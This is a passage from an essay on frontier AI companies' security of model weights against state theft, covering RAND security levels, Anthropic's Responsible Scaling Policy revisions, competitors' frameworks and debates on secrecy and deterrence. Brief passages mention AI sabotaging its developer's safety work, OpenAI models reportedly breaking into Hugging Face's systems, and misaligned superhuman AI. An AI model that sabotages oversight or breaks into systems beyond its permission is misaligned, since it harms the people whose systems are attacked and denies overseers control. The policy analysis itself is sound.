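One former OpenAI researcher told them that this was too kind to OpenAI. He thought its leaders knew that China had probably got in, and didn't care. He said they would not lose their jobs over bad security, but could lose their power and their chance at glory if better security made them fall behind in the race to AGI. He stressed that he was guessing and had no direct knowledge of their thinking.

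Jeffrey Ladish offered a less personal explanation in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. Ladish runs Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, and he worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022. At one point that year, the team was just Ladish and one colleague, both part-time. By the time of his talk, it had a few dozen people and expected to double soon. That growth is hard to call plain neglect, although a security team that starts with two part-timers could grow many times over and still be too small.

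Ladish's informed guess was that most companies were between SL2 and SL3. Aschenbrenner's remark four months later that they could barely keep out amateurs therefore looks like an exaggeration. Ladish still expected that states had already stolen weights or other crucial secrets. He reasoned that most state hacking never becomes public, since most of the targets on leaked NSA lists never appeared in public reports of attacks. Such thefts didn't alarm him much, because he thought the models of the time could not yet cause a catastrophe.

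Ladish thought commercial incentives might lead companies to reach SL3, and some of them SL4, because weights are valuable property. But he guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, and warned that this estimate was not well calibrated. If two companies have $9 billion each, and one spends $3 billion on security while the other spends almost nothing, the second has about 50% more to spend on everything else. If both spend the $3 billion, neither gains an advantage. Ladish therefore expected some companies to underinvest in security even if others did everything they could, and he wanted the government to intervene.

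Governments have the best attackers, and a company needs them to test its defences because hired testers can't legally plant spies or threaten staff. But Ladish did not want the government to take over, because most of the best defenders work at technology companies and hackers have broken into the NSA and the FBI too. He also feared giving a government a monopoly on such a powerful technology. He suggested some form of partnership but admitted that he had no clear plan for one.

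### Calls to require more

Heiding and Inglis blame Silicon Valley for having "prioritized speed over security", but much of their evidence concerns the developers' suppliers. They describe a flaw in Nvidia's systems that could have let attackers steal model weights, an attack on Nvidia's chips that could distort the training of a model, and weaknesses in widely used open-source software. Researchers found all of these, and there is no evidence that attackers found them first. These findings show that a system built from other companies' parts is hard to secure, but they are weak evidence of how much effort the developers have made. When Heiding and Inglis discuss a frontier developer's own precautions, they credit Anthropic, which reportedly requires several employees, each with a separate key or credential, to approve access to its most sensitive weights.

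Their essay is more helpful on what companies could do next. An attacker who controls a company's servers could hide stolen data in what looks like normal traffic. To catch this, the company can rerun a small sample of its model's requests on an isolated system that it trusts and compare the answers. Someone then reviews any that differ. Because the company checks only a sample, the cost stays fairly low even with millions of requests a day.

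Heiding and Inglis want the US government to require frontier developers to adopt minimum controls on weight storage, the training process and insiders' access. They also want Congress to designate AI as critical infrastructure, so that the federal cybersecurity agency could enforce basic standards and companies would have to report attacks. To offset the cost, they would reduce the legal liability of companies that adopt controls such as shared approval for access to weights.

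Two former White House officials made this argument in December 2026, when the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who had led intelligence operations at the NSA, pointed to a mismatch between what the companies say about risk and what they spend on cybersecurity (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). She thought they could do much more and "should frankly be required to". Her background equips her to judge what a capable state can steal, but the accounts of her remarks give no figures for either company's spending, so it is harder to judge the size of the mismatch.

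Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said that she and others had been "warning about this for years". She wants the companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control over their suppliers and restrict what employees can access. Mehta (2026) noted in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that these steps could slow the development of models. Rosen also thinks the government should share classified threat assessments with the companies. That would help most if executives underestimate foreign spies, as the Harris brothers believe. If executives understand the threat and have decided they can get away with weak security, the assessments won't change much, and Neuberger's call for requirements makes more sense.

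### From weak security to neglect

The critics word the charge differently, but most versions of it follow the same steps:

1. Developers sincerely expect to build, within a few years, AI that would give a hostile state an enormous advantage.
2. They accept that the theft of such a model could do grave harm.
3. Their present security would not stop a capable state from stealing it.
4. They could do more to protect it than they are doing.
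5. Therefore they do not take the risk seriously.

The weakest part of the argument is the move from step 4 to step 5. Interviews with staff give some support to the first step, the companies' published policies support the second, and Anthropic concedes the third. Neuberger, Aschenbrenner and Ladish all assert the fourth, which is easy to believe because almost any organisation could do more about almost any risk. To conclude from it that a company isn't serious, a critic has to show that the company rejected a measure whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks, and that it did so because it discounted the danger.

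A company can take a danger seriously and still turn down a worthwhile security measure. Suppose it puts the chance of a theft next year at 10% and the damage at $100 billion, of which $5 billion would fall on the company itself. A measure that costs $1 billion and halves the chance of theft would prevent $5 billion of damage on average, but only $250 million of that would be the company's own loss. If the company cared only about its own losses, it would decline to pay, even if it believed all of its own warnings. It would then be guilty of neglecting other people's safety, a serious charge, despite understanding the risk.

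Weak security is better evidence of neglect when the missing measure was cheap. If OpenAI left a known route to its weights open for months, competition is a poor excuse, because fixing one reported flaw rarely takes a large share of a company's budget. However, most specific reports of this kind date from 2025 or earlier and come from anonymous sources. The changes Rosen asked for in December 2026 are much more expensive. A company might refuse them out of greed or because it fears that a less careful rival would reach AGI first, and its security would look equally weak to outsiders in both cases.

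## The developers' defence that no company can do it alone

Developers answer the charge of neglect by arguing that a company that stopped to build much stronger protections would fall behind less careful competitors. Anthropic makes this argument most fully in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, Anthropic says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the more careful companies could no longer do useful safety work. It calls this a collective action problem, in which each company does worse by acting alone, though all would gain if all acted. It concedes that the situation hasn't arisen yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

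This is an argument against pausing, but a company can often improve its security without a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy in February 2026, explained in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, why meeting the old policy's security requirements could have meant pausing. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that within two years they would have models that, under the old policy, required protection against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing development, potentially for years. The only alternative he saw was to prioritise security so heavily that the effect would be similar, for instance by releasing models only in very limited settings.

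Suppose three developers have equally good models, and each has a 30% chance of losing its weights to a state this year. If the risks are independent, the chance that the state gets at least one model is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If one developer makes its weights impossible to steal, that chance only falls to 1 − 0.7², or 51%. The reduction might be even smaller in practice, because a state can target the developer with the weakest security. But if one developer is well ahead of the others, its weights are the ones worth stealing, and protecting them removes most of the danger whatever its rivals do. The defence is therefore much stronger for a company in a close race than for one with a clear lead.

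### Anthropic's plans and its recommendations

The main part of Anthropic's policy is a table with a row for each of four dangers:

- AI that helps people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons
- AI that can stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new ones
- AI systems with so much access that they could sabotage efforts to prevent a later catastrophe
- AI that automates research in fields such as AI itself

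For each danger, one column lists the plans Anthropic expects to carry out regardless of what other companies do, and another lists what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

Under the recommendation for automated research, a developer should make "a strong argument" that nobody, including a team backed by a top-tier state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. Anthropic expects this to require security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". It also wants controls that would stop even the company's chief executive from misusing the model.

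In the column for its own plans, Anthropic lists research projects on unusually strong security, central logs of all critical development work, systematic tests of how its models behave and published reports on risk, but not SL4 or any other RAND level. Anthropic also recommends SL4 in the row on new chemical and biological weapons, and again leaves it out of its own plans. It says it expects to meet its own recommendations only in the other two rows, neither of which calls for SL4.

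Even the recommended SL4 may be too weak. A model that could automate AI research would probably be a top-priority target for the most capable states, and stopping their top-priority operations takes SL5. Anthropic does say that the level should depend on which attackers remain outside a credible safety regime, and that companies and states inside the regime need not treat each other as threats. SL4 might be enough if the United States and China both belonged to such a regime, but it looks low without one.

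In July 2026 Anthropic also clarified when the recommendation for automated research would apply. Suppose AI tools make research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but overall progress stays level because other sources of progress are drying up. Anthropic would not count this as dramatic acceleration. That makes sense if the aim is to detect runaway self-improvement, which is what Anthropic says the threshold is for. It makes less sense as a trigger for better security, because the model would be just as useful to a thief whether or not its owner's progress was speeding up. (The separate test, whether models could replace Anthropic's research staff, would still apply.)

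### Promises that depend on competitors

Some of Anthropic's other commitments apply only in particular competitive situations. If one of its models has crossed the automated-research threshold or is about to, and Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it has promised to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It can end the delay if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

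If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it promises to match or exceed their overall protection and to delay its own work if necessary. If just one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay anything.

None of these commitments covers a competitor that is close behind and less careful. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about the AI industry, called this the most likely scenario in his detailed critique, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Karnofsky's account supports this view, since he believes some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in that situation.

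The promise to match careful competitors may rarely take effect either, because Anthropic would need strong evidence about what those competitors do. Zach Stein-Perlman, who assesses companies' safety practices at AI Lab Watch, points out that a company can't simply demonstrate how secure it is. Each company can therefore reasonably suspect the others of cutting corners. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

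Anthropic must follow some procedures if it decides to go ahead because its rivals' models are dangerous anyway. When the industry-wide risk is high, it must publish a comparison with competitors, explain the benefits of continuing and list what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major part in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must approve the risk report. These rules make the decision harder to hide but don't improve the weights' protection against theft.

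### How Anthropic's promise about states changed

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised some protection against states. Before training a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards, it would ensure that non-state attackers were unlikely to be able to steal the model's weights and that states "cannot steal them without significant expense". It also committed to pause whenever it could build more powerful models than it could protect, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

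The 2023 policy also rejected an early form of the argument from competition. Anthropic measured a model's danger against a world without other advanced AI, so that it could not excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's. It wrote that other companies' models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards imminent global catastrophe.

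Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), as rewritten that October, required ASL-3 security to protect against state hackers who used broad, untargeted techniques, but no longer against state programmes "that specifically target us". The new wording was clearer than "significant expense" and narrower, because a state that wants a particular company's model will target that company. Anthropic explained that it would apply ASL-3 only to models that testing had shown would not meaningfully increase such a state's ability to do harm. For AI that could dramatically accelerate AI research, it expected to require a higher standard that would stop "state-level adversaries".

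Anthropic was more optimistic in 2024 about what it could do. It said it believed the safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". But it added a much broader exception in a footnote. If another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own, reasoning that it would add little to the total risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. After 2024, all of Anthropic's safeguards depended on what its competitors did, though many readers didn't notice.

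Anthropic's next change, in May 2025, was to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones from the ASL-3 security standard. The 2024 policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". This matters for protection against states because a spy agency can recruit or blackmail an employee, or take over the employee's computer. Anthropic said the dangers ASL-3 addressed didn't depend much on insider theft. For weapons, it worried about many people getting an unrestricted model, which it thought more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick that gets round a model's restrictions) than through theft. For automated research, it worried about the AI itself sabotaging the company's work.

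Stein-Perlman didn't believe this was the full explanation. He called the change a last-minute exception and presumed that Anthropic had made it because it had to meet the standard and couldn't. Karnofsky's later account partly supports him. Some people at Anthropic had believed they were aiming to stop even sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, and Karnofsky thought this was unrealistic in the time they had. Anthropic may well have also believed its official explanation. But it narrowed the standard in the same month that it had to meet it, so outsiders have good reason to suspect that the deadline influenced its analysis.

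After that change, Anthropic still described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It dropped that language in version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from February 2026, which was the first version to separate Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations to the industry. SL4 appeared only among the recommendations. According to GovAI, which researches AI governance, Anthropic used to start with a high standard that it could lower if competitors did less, but now starts with a lower one that it will raise only if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. GovAI also stressed that Anthropic hadn't removed any protection already in place.

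Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. Tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, governments had shown little interest in regulation, and a company might be unable to put the strongest safeguards in place alone. As evidence for the last point, it cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. That is a good reason not to promise protection against every operation a state could mount, but it doesn't show that a single company can't reach SL4, the level Anthropic recommends.

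In 2023, before he joined Anthropic, Karnofsky helped develop the idea of these policies with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Even then he thought that protecting weights against states would be unachievable if transformative AI came very soon. He still thought it useful for companies to agree that such protection was desirable, start working towards it and eventually "figure something out". He says he never expected people to read the policies as promises to act alone, and he holds Anthropic responsible for giving that impression.

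### What the other developers have put in writing

Anthropic's competitors have also published frameworks. The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 policy with 2025 descriptions of those frameworks by Stein-Perlman and by a team at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. SaferAI's description is in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

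| Company | Security described | Capability that calls for it | State attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ASL-3 or better in its own plans; about SL4 as a recommendation to the industry | SL4 for new chemical or biological weapons and for automated AI research | Named in the recommendation for automated research |
| OpenAI | A "High" standard, with a "Critical" one to follow | "High" and "Critical" levels of ability in areas such as hacking and AI self-improvement | No attackers specified |
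| Google DeepMind | Recommended levels from about SL2 to about SL4 | About SL4 once people are largely out of AI research, and about SL3 slightly before | Covered through RAND's definition of SL4 |
| Meta | Access for only a small number of experts | Its "Critical" level of risk | None in the passages SaferAI quotes |
| xAI | "Appropriate information security standards" | Its draft had specific thresholds, which the final version removed | None in the passages SaferAI quotes |

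Google DeepMind is the clearest of the four about how strong its security should be, because it uses RAND's levels. But it repeatedly calls these levels recommendations, and it says that whether it adopts them may depend on whether other companies adopt something similar. Its position is therefore close to Anthropic's, but it gives less detail about what it would do alone.

OpenAI describes its "High" standard at some length without saying whom it should keep out. Stein-Perlman thought its themes sounded like SL2 or slightly better. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement is very high. One way to reach it is for AI to produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Before that point, a model could already do enough valuable research to be well worth stealing.

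OpenAI can also lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable ones, but its conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2024 footnote. OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the competitor has done, judge that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also stay more protective than the competitor, which would be easy if the competitor had almost no safeguards.

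G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, made the most explicit promise to protect its models from states. It aims to make theft of its more dangerous models "highly unlikely" even by a state-sponsored organisation. SaferAI gave this part of G42's framework 90%, the highest score for any company's security thresholds, though SaferAI had helped G42 write the framework. The promise is also easy for G42 to make for now, since few states would try to steal its models before those of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

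### SaferAI's scores

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it governs itself, with the four areas weighted equally. Two researchers gave the initial scores and two others checked them for consistency. A company got 0% on a criterion its framework didn't mention and 100% on one it addressed in an exemplary way, and tentative wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than a commitment such as "we will".

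| Company | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |

Low scores were to be expected because the researchers deliberately set an aspirational standard and AI companies have had only a few years to develop these practices. It is more damaging that a company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. Competition doesn't obviously explain that difference, because each of those practices had already been adopted in writing by at least one competitor.

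Companies fell short on security in different ways. SaferAI separately assessed whether each company said how secure its models should be and whether it described the measures it would use. Meta scored 75% for the first and 10% for the second, while OpenAI scored 10% and 40%. Anthropic also scored 40% for measures, and xAI scored zero. Amazon scored highest for measures, at 74%, with nearly three pages on its security, including the encryption standards it uses.

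These scores rate documents, so a company with excellent security would do badly if its framework were terse, and a company could do well even if it broke its promises. SaferAI notes that xAI released Grok 4 without the usual published report on the model, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. The study also gave credit for having a process, regardless of its quality. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind in this study, but AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

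SaferAI assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so its scores don't reflect the 2026 rewrite, which could have raised or lowered the security score. SaferAI marked Anthropic down because version 2.2 left the standard above ASL-3 undefined. Anthropic has since named SL4, which is much clearer, but it no longer promises to reach the higher standard itself.

### Preparing for security that nobody will adopt alone

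Stein-Perlman accepts much of the developers' defence. He thinks SL5 would be very burdensome, mainly because it would slow development, and that a company adopting it alone would become less competitive. Before the 2026 rewrite, he complained that companies were planning for only SL3 or SL4 even for very powerful AI. He argues that if a rival can immediately steal an AI that greatly accelerates research, the developer can't slow down to make it safe without losing the race. On this view, weak security adds to the competitive pressure that companies use to excuse it.

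He wants companies to prepare so that they can switch to SL5 quickly when they need it, not to run at SL5 today. He gathered from conversations with security specialists that the work would take at least a couple of years at any reasonable cost. Some of it can wait until AI can help, so companies should start with the parts that AI won't speed up much. This is a strong reply to the defence because preparation takes money and attention but doesn't require a company to stop training models while its rivals continue.

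Stein-Perlman also wanted companies to say what security would be appropriate if they had no competitors, and to admit publicly when they fell short of it. Anthropic has since done much of this. Its policy includes recommendations for the whole industry, and it has promised to address the gaps between those recommendations and its own practice in its risk reports. But he expected an honest company to say that SL5 was appropriate for AI that made its employees ten times faster, which he estimated would make overall progress about three times faster. Anthropic recommends SL4 for AI that doubles the speed of progress, and its table has no row for anything beyond that.

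### Goals and commitments

Mowshowitz objects to the form of Anthropic's new policy more than to the level of security. He calls it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change any of it and judges for itself whether its safety argument is strong. He adds that people who trust Anthropic to make that judgement might not trust OpenAI, Meta or xAI to make it. And if Anthropic is right about what would keep the industry safe, by its own account anything less is not enough.

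He also regrets that Anthropic has dropped its 2023 promise to prepare for a pause by arranging its finances so that it could afford one. The current policy still commits Anthropic to delay its work if necessary when it has a clear lead or when all its competitors are careful. But a company that has budgeted for uninterrupted growth may find such a delay very hard to carry out.

Karnofsky replies that the old commitments were having bad effects inside the company. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would have required a pause or slowdown that could have badly damaged the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models fell short of the thresholds and that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted to remove the temptation.

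Karnofsky also argues that ambitious goals work only if people think they can reach them. The old policy got many teams to work on blocking jailbreaks, and he believes Anthropic became more resistant to them than it otherwise would have. It also pushed the company to control how quickly data can leave its systems, which makes it harder to copy a huge file of weights unnoticed. But the goals for the next security standard were so daunting that staff could either gamble on long shots or make gradual improvements and hope the deadline didn't come soon. He expects a published list of achievable goals to work better, because missing one would embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and show up in performance reviews.

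This is useful evidence about how such policies work from the inside, though it comes from the person who campaigned for the change. It also supports adding achievable goals more than it supports removing the harder commitment. Karnofsky thinks keeping both would have given staff two incompatible plans for the same work. Anthropic has made some progress under the new system. By April 2026 it had launched its research projects on extreme security and replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals. It has promised to try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it, but it still judges its own progress.

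GovAI's researchers disliked the rewrite at first but came round to it, because they thought an honest policy was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still thought that if, as Anthropic argues, no company can solve the problem alone, it should be pressing hard for regulation that binds all of them, and its efforts seemed to fall short of that. Anthropic does say in the policy that the best solution is probably for outside bodies to decide whether each frontier developer's safety case is adequate. Karnofsky agrees that the matter can't be left to the companies, but he doesn't think sufficient regulation is likely soon.

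GovAI also pointed to commitments Anthropic could make on its own, such as a minimum number of staff or a minimum budget for its safety goals. Anthropic came close to this for security in its 2024 policy, which estimated that meeting the ASL-3 standard would take roughly 5–10% of its employees. Version 3.4 gives no such figure, although a staffing minimum would not require Anthropic to pause or its competitors to cooperate.

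## The view that strict secrecy would do harm

Some people who accept that AGI may be near, or leave the question open, think that strict secrecy at AI companies could make the world more dangerous. By contrast, critics who accuse the companies of neglect and developers who cite competition mostly agree that stronger security would be good if companies could manage it. Few people who hold the first view want to leave model weights unguarded. They mainly object to security so strict that rivals, the public and even most of a company's own staff can't see what it is building, which is close to what Aschenbrenner proposed.

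### Whether theft discourages a race

Peter Jordan argued in a forum post, *Hot Take*, that theft might slow the race to AGI. He imagined two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, training one would bring neither profit nor military advantage, so only a philanthropist would pay for AGI. If nobody could steal a model, the first company or country to reach AGI could dominate everyone else, so they would all have a huge incentive to race. The real world is somewhere in between, and each improvement in security moves it towards the second extreme.

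Another post, *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, argues that better security also makes losing worse, because the loser is less likely to catch up by stealing the winner's model. For example, if being the only country with AGI is worth 100 to that country and −100 to its rival, and neither gains or loses when both have it, then the difference between winning and losing is 200 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the loser steals the model. Reducing *p* from 90% to 20% raises that difference from 20 to 160. The post presents this as one plausible effect of better security and doesn't claim that better security is bad overall.

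Jordan noticed a problem with his own argument that he couldn't explain. If states could almost certainly steal the leading companies' models, as he believed, investors should have been unwilling to pay for them, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion. The reason may be that spy agencies don't compete for customers. If China copied OpenAI's weights, American businesses would probably keep paying OpenAI, which would soon have a better model to sell. Theft by states would then leave most of the commercial reward intact, and weak security would mainly discourage racing for military advantage.

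Theft could make even a race between governments more frantic. Stein-Perlman argues that it removes the lead a developer needs to slow down for safety. After a theft, neither side knows how far ahead it is.

The best reply to Jordan is that theft also gives dangerous models to people who have no safeguards. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a recent essay, reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. The essay also calls a similar jump in biological capabilities plausible within six to twelve months. If that happens, a stolen model could help someone start a pandemic.

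Jordan concedes that the case for security is much stronger for anyone mainly worried about misuse. He suggests that companies that knew they were insecure might choose not to create dangerous capabilities, but companies have shown little sign of doing this. Anthropic built a model that found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser, although its security standard didn't cover attacks by capable states. Jordan's argument also only requires that rival governments can steal from each other, so it gives companies no reason to leave themselves open to theft by criminals or terrorists.

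### Secrecy and the people inside it

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, used to think openness about AGI would be bad for humanity because it would intensify competition. He explained why he had changed his mind in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He guessed that companies already took three to nine months to announce a new frontier capability. He expected them to hide AGI for longer while using it to automate their research and build something stronger.

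During that time, a few dozen people would have to judge whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of their worries to take seriously. Kokotajlo thought the company would bring in the president early. A president who had already agreed to the secrecy would tend to see a whistleblower as a traitor. He thought the most likely result was a superhuman system with the wrong goals that this small group believed to be safe. If the system instead did what they wanted, they would have unprecedented power over everyone else. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of AI that companies use internally, explains that such a group could threaten a government because, with highly advanced AI, it might not need the many conspirators that a traditional coup requires.

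Strict security also makes it harder for people inside a company to find mistakes. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, points out that when a company divides up information about its models, fewer people look at each part. The forum post *Implications of the AI security gap* says a researcher under strict security might wait for approval before running an experiment and then be unable to export the results in case they revealed too much about the weights. Such security would slow safety research along with other work.

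Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, worries more about secrecy imposed by governments. In his August 2026 essay *Locked Down*, he argues that classification reinforces itself. Once the important facts are secret, intelligence agencies can say that only they understand the problem, and nobody outside can show otherwise. He contrasts this with the aftermath of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Two independent organisations, Redwood Research and METR, got the job of evaluating what had gone wrong. Leicht concedes that the security case for more government control is too strong to defeat directly. He wants to protect whistleblowers, keep civilian agencies involved and build up outside evaluators until they are better at testing models than the National Security Agency.

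These are good reasons to worry about secrecy, but a company can secure its weights without hiding what its models can do. Kokotajlo himself proposes that AI companies publish their best internal test results and their arguments that their systems are safe, let employees criticise those arguments in public, and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use. Terrorists still wouldn't get the weights, and he thinks China would learn little from the disclosures that it didn't already know from spying. He points out that Stalin knew about the Manhattan Project while it was being kept secret from Congress.

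Under his plan, one of those ten thousand researchers could collect answers to train a rival model. The plan also leaves open how much a company should publish about its methods. Outside scientists need some of that information to judge whether a system is safe, but RAND says in a report on algorithmic insights that leaked methods could save an adversary years of work.

Security can also spread power within a company. If several people must approve any use of the weights, a chief executive can't secretly misuse them. Anthropic recommends controls that would achieve this for AI that automates research. Weak security doesn't prevent a seizure of power, because, as *AI Behind Closed Doors* notes in passing, an insider or outsider who stole the system could attempt one too.

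### A secret project as a provocation

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to race to AGI. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that such a race would defeat its own purpose. They write about superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They accept two assumptions for the sake of argument, because the case for racing depends on them: that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this.

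If both are true, security puts the United States in a dilemma. If Chinese spies can get into the project, China keeps pace and the Americans have done much of its research for it. If they can't, China faces permanent military inferiority and has reason to attack American data centres or chip factories before the project is finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways out:

- China doesn't realise what superintelligence would mean. In that case China isn't racing, and the United States has no reason to race either.
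- The United States hides how close it is. This is unlikely to work, because a project this large would show in its energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers' movements.
- China thinks it may win and so doesn't attack. The race would then be so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

They add that a technology able to overpower any army would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and that whoever controlled it could overpower the rest of their own country. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which builds on their work, warns that a race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

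If racing is this dangerous, each country should prefer to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and illustrate it with made-up pairs of payoffs, with the country's own payoff first.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **Country races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(Their own table has the 2 and the 0 the other way round if you read it in the usual order, but their text makes it clear that this is what they mean.)

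If the country thinks there is a probability *q* that its rival will hold back, holding back is worth 10*q* on average, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + *q*. Holding back is better whenever *q* is above 1/9, or about 11%. So the countries need some way to check on each other, but it can be far from perfect.

This result depends heavily on the value of winning alone. If that value were 8 instead of 2, *q* would have to be above a third. If it were more than 10, each country would race whatever it expected the other to do. A government confident that it could control superintelligence might well see the payoffs that way. Katzke and Futerman themselves give the example of a government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. That government would go ahead.

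Strict secrecy worsens the problem because it makes it harder for either side to believe that the other is holding back. But an agreement would also need strong security. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) reviewed ways countries could check on each other and found that most needed years of research. They list protecting weights from theft among the measures that have to start early. Inspectors can monitor everything a model does by watching its data centre, as long as no stolen copies exist elsewhere. A country could therefore let inspectors count its chips and still guard its weights closely.

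### Deterrence that depends on weak security

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also expect a secret national project to provoke an attack, but they want to use that threat as a deterrent. Dan Hendrycks directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta. They think a treaty without verification would be ineffective, and rely instead on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, no country can make a bid for superintelligence because its rivals would detect the attempt and sabotage it.

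A rival could respond in steps, starting by spying on the developers' messages and devices, then stealing weights or secretly sabotaging a training run. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb it. Hendrycks and colleagues think the early steps are easy, since a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most companies. They also think a country couldn't protect itself by putting its data centres underground. That would take three to five times as long as building normally, cost several hundred billion dollars and still leave the project open to hackers and insiders. They recommend that countries formally agree not to fortify their data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972.

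Yet they also urge companies to protect their weights. The two recommendations are consistent because they concern different thieves. Threats can restrain a superpower even if it has a powerful model, because it has a great deal to lose, but terrorists are much harder to deter and so have to be kept from getting such models. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want security strong enough to stop well-funded terrorists and employees who would leak weights on principle, but not the most capable states, which is close to SL3 on RAND's scale. They regard protection against superpowers as implausible and self-destructive, partly because more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, who might take their skills elsewhere if the companies pushed them out.

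This view conflicts with Anthropic's recommendation of about SL4 for AI that automates research. Hendrycks and colleagues consider the higher levels of security undesirable even if someone else pays for them, because rivals may decide to bomb a project they can't watch or disrupt.

In practice it is hard to leave a company open to foreign states while keeping criminals out. A flaw in Slack that China can use may also be for sale to criminals, and stolen weights could leak again from the country that stole them. A company also can't control what a foreign agency does once it is inside. Spies who came to watch might copy the model or tamper with it, and *Implications of the AI security gap* warns that sabotage alone could cause a catastrophe. The plan also depends on governments recognising a dangerous project in time and not mistaking an ordinary project for a dangerous one. Hendrycks and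 colleagues suggest inspections to reduce that risk, possibly by AI systems that would report only whether a site was following the rules. But governments that accepted inspections could also verify the kind of agreement that Katzke and Futerman want, with less need for the threat of sabotage.

### The cost of a false alarm

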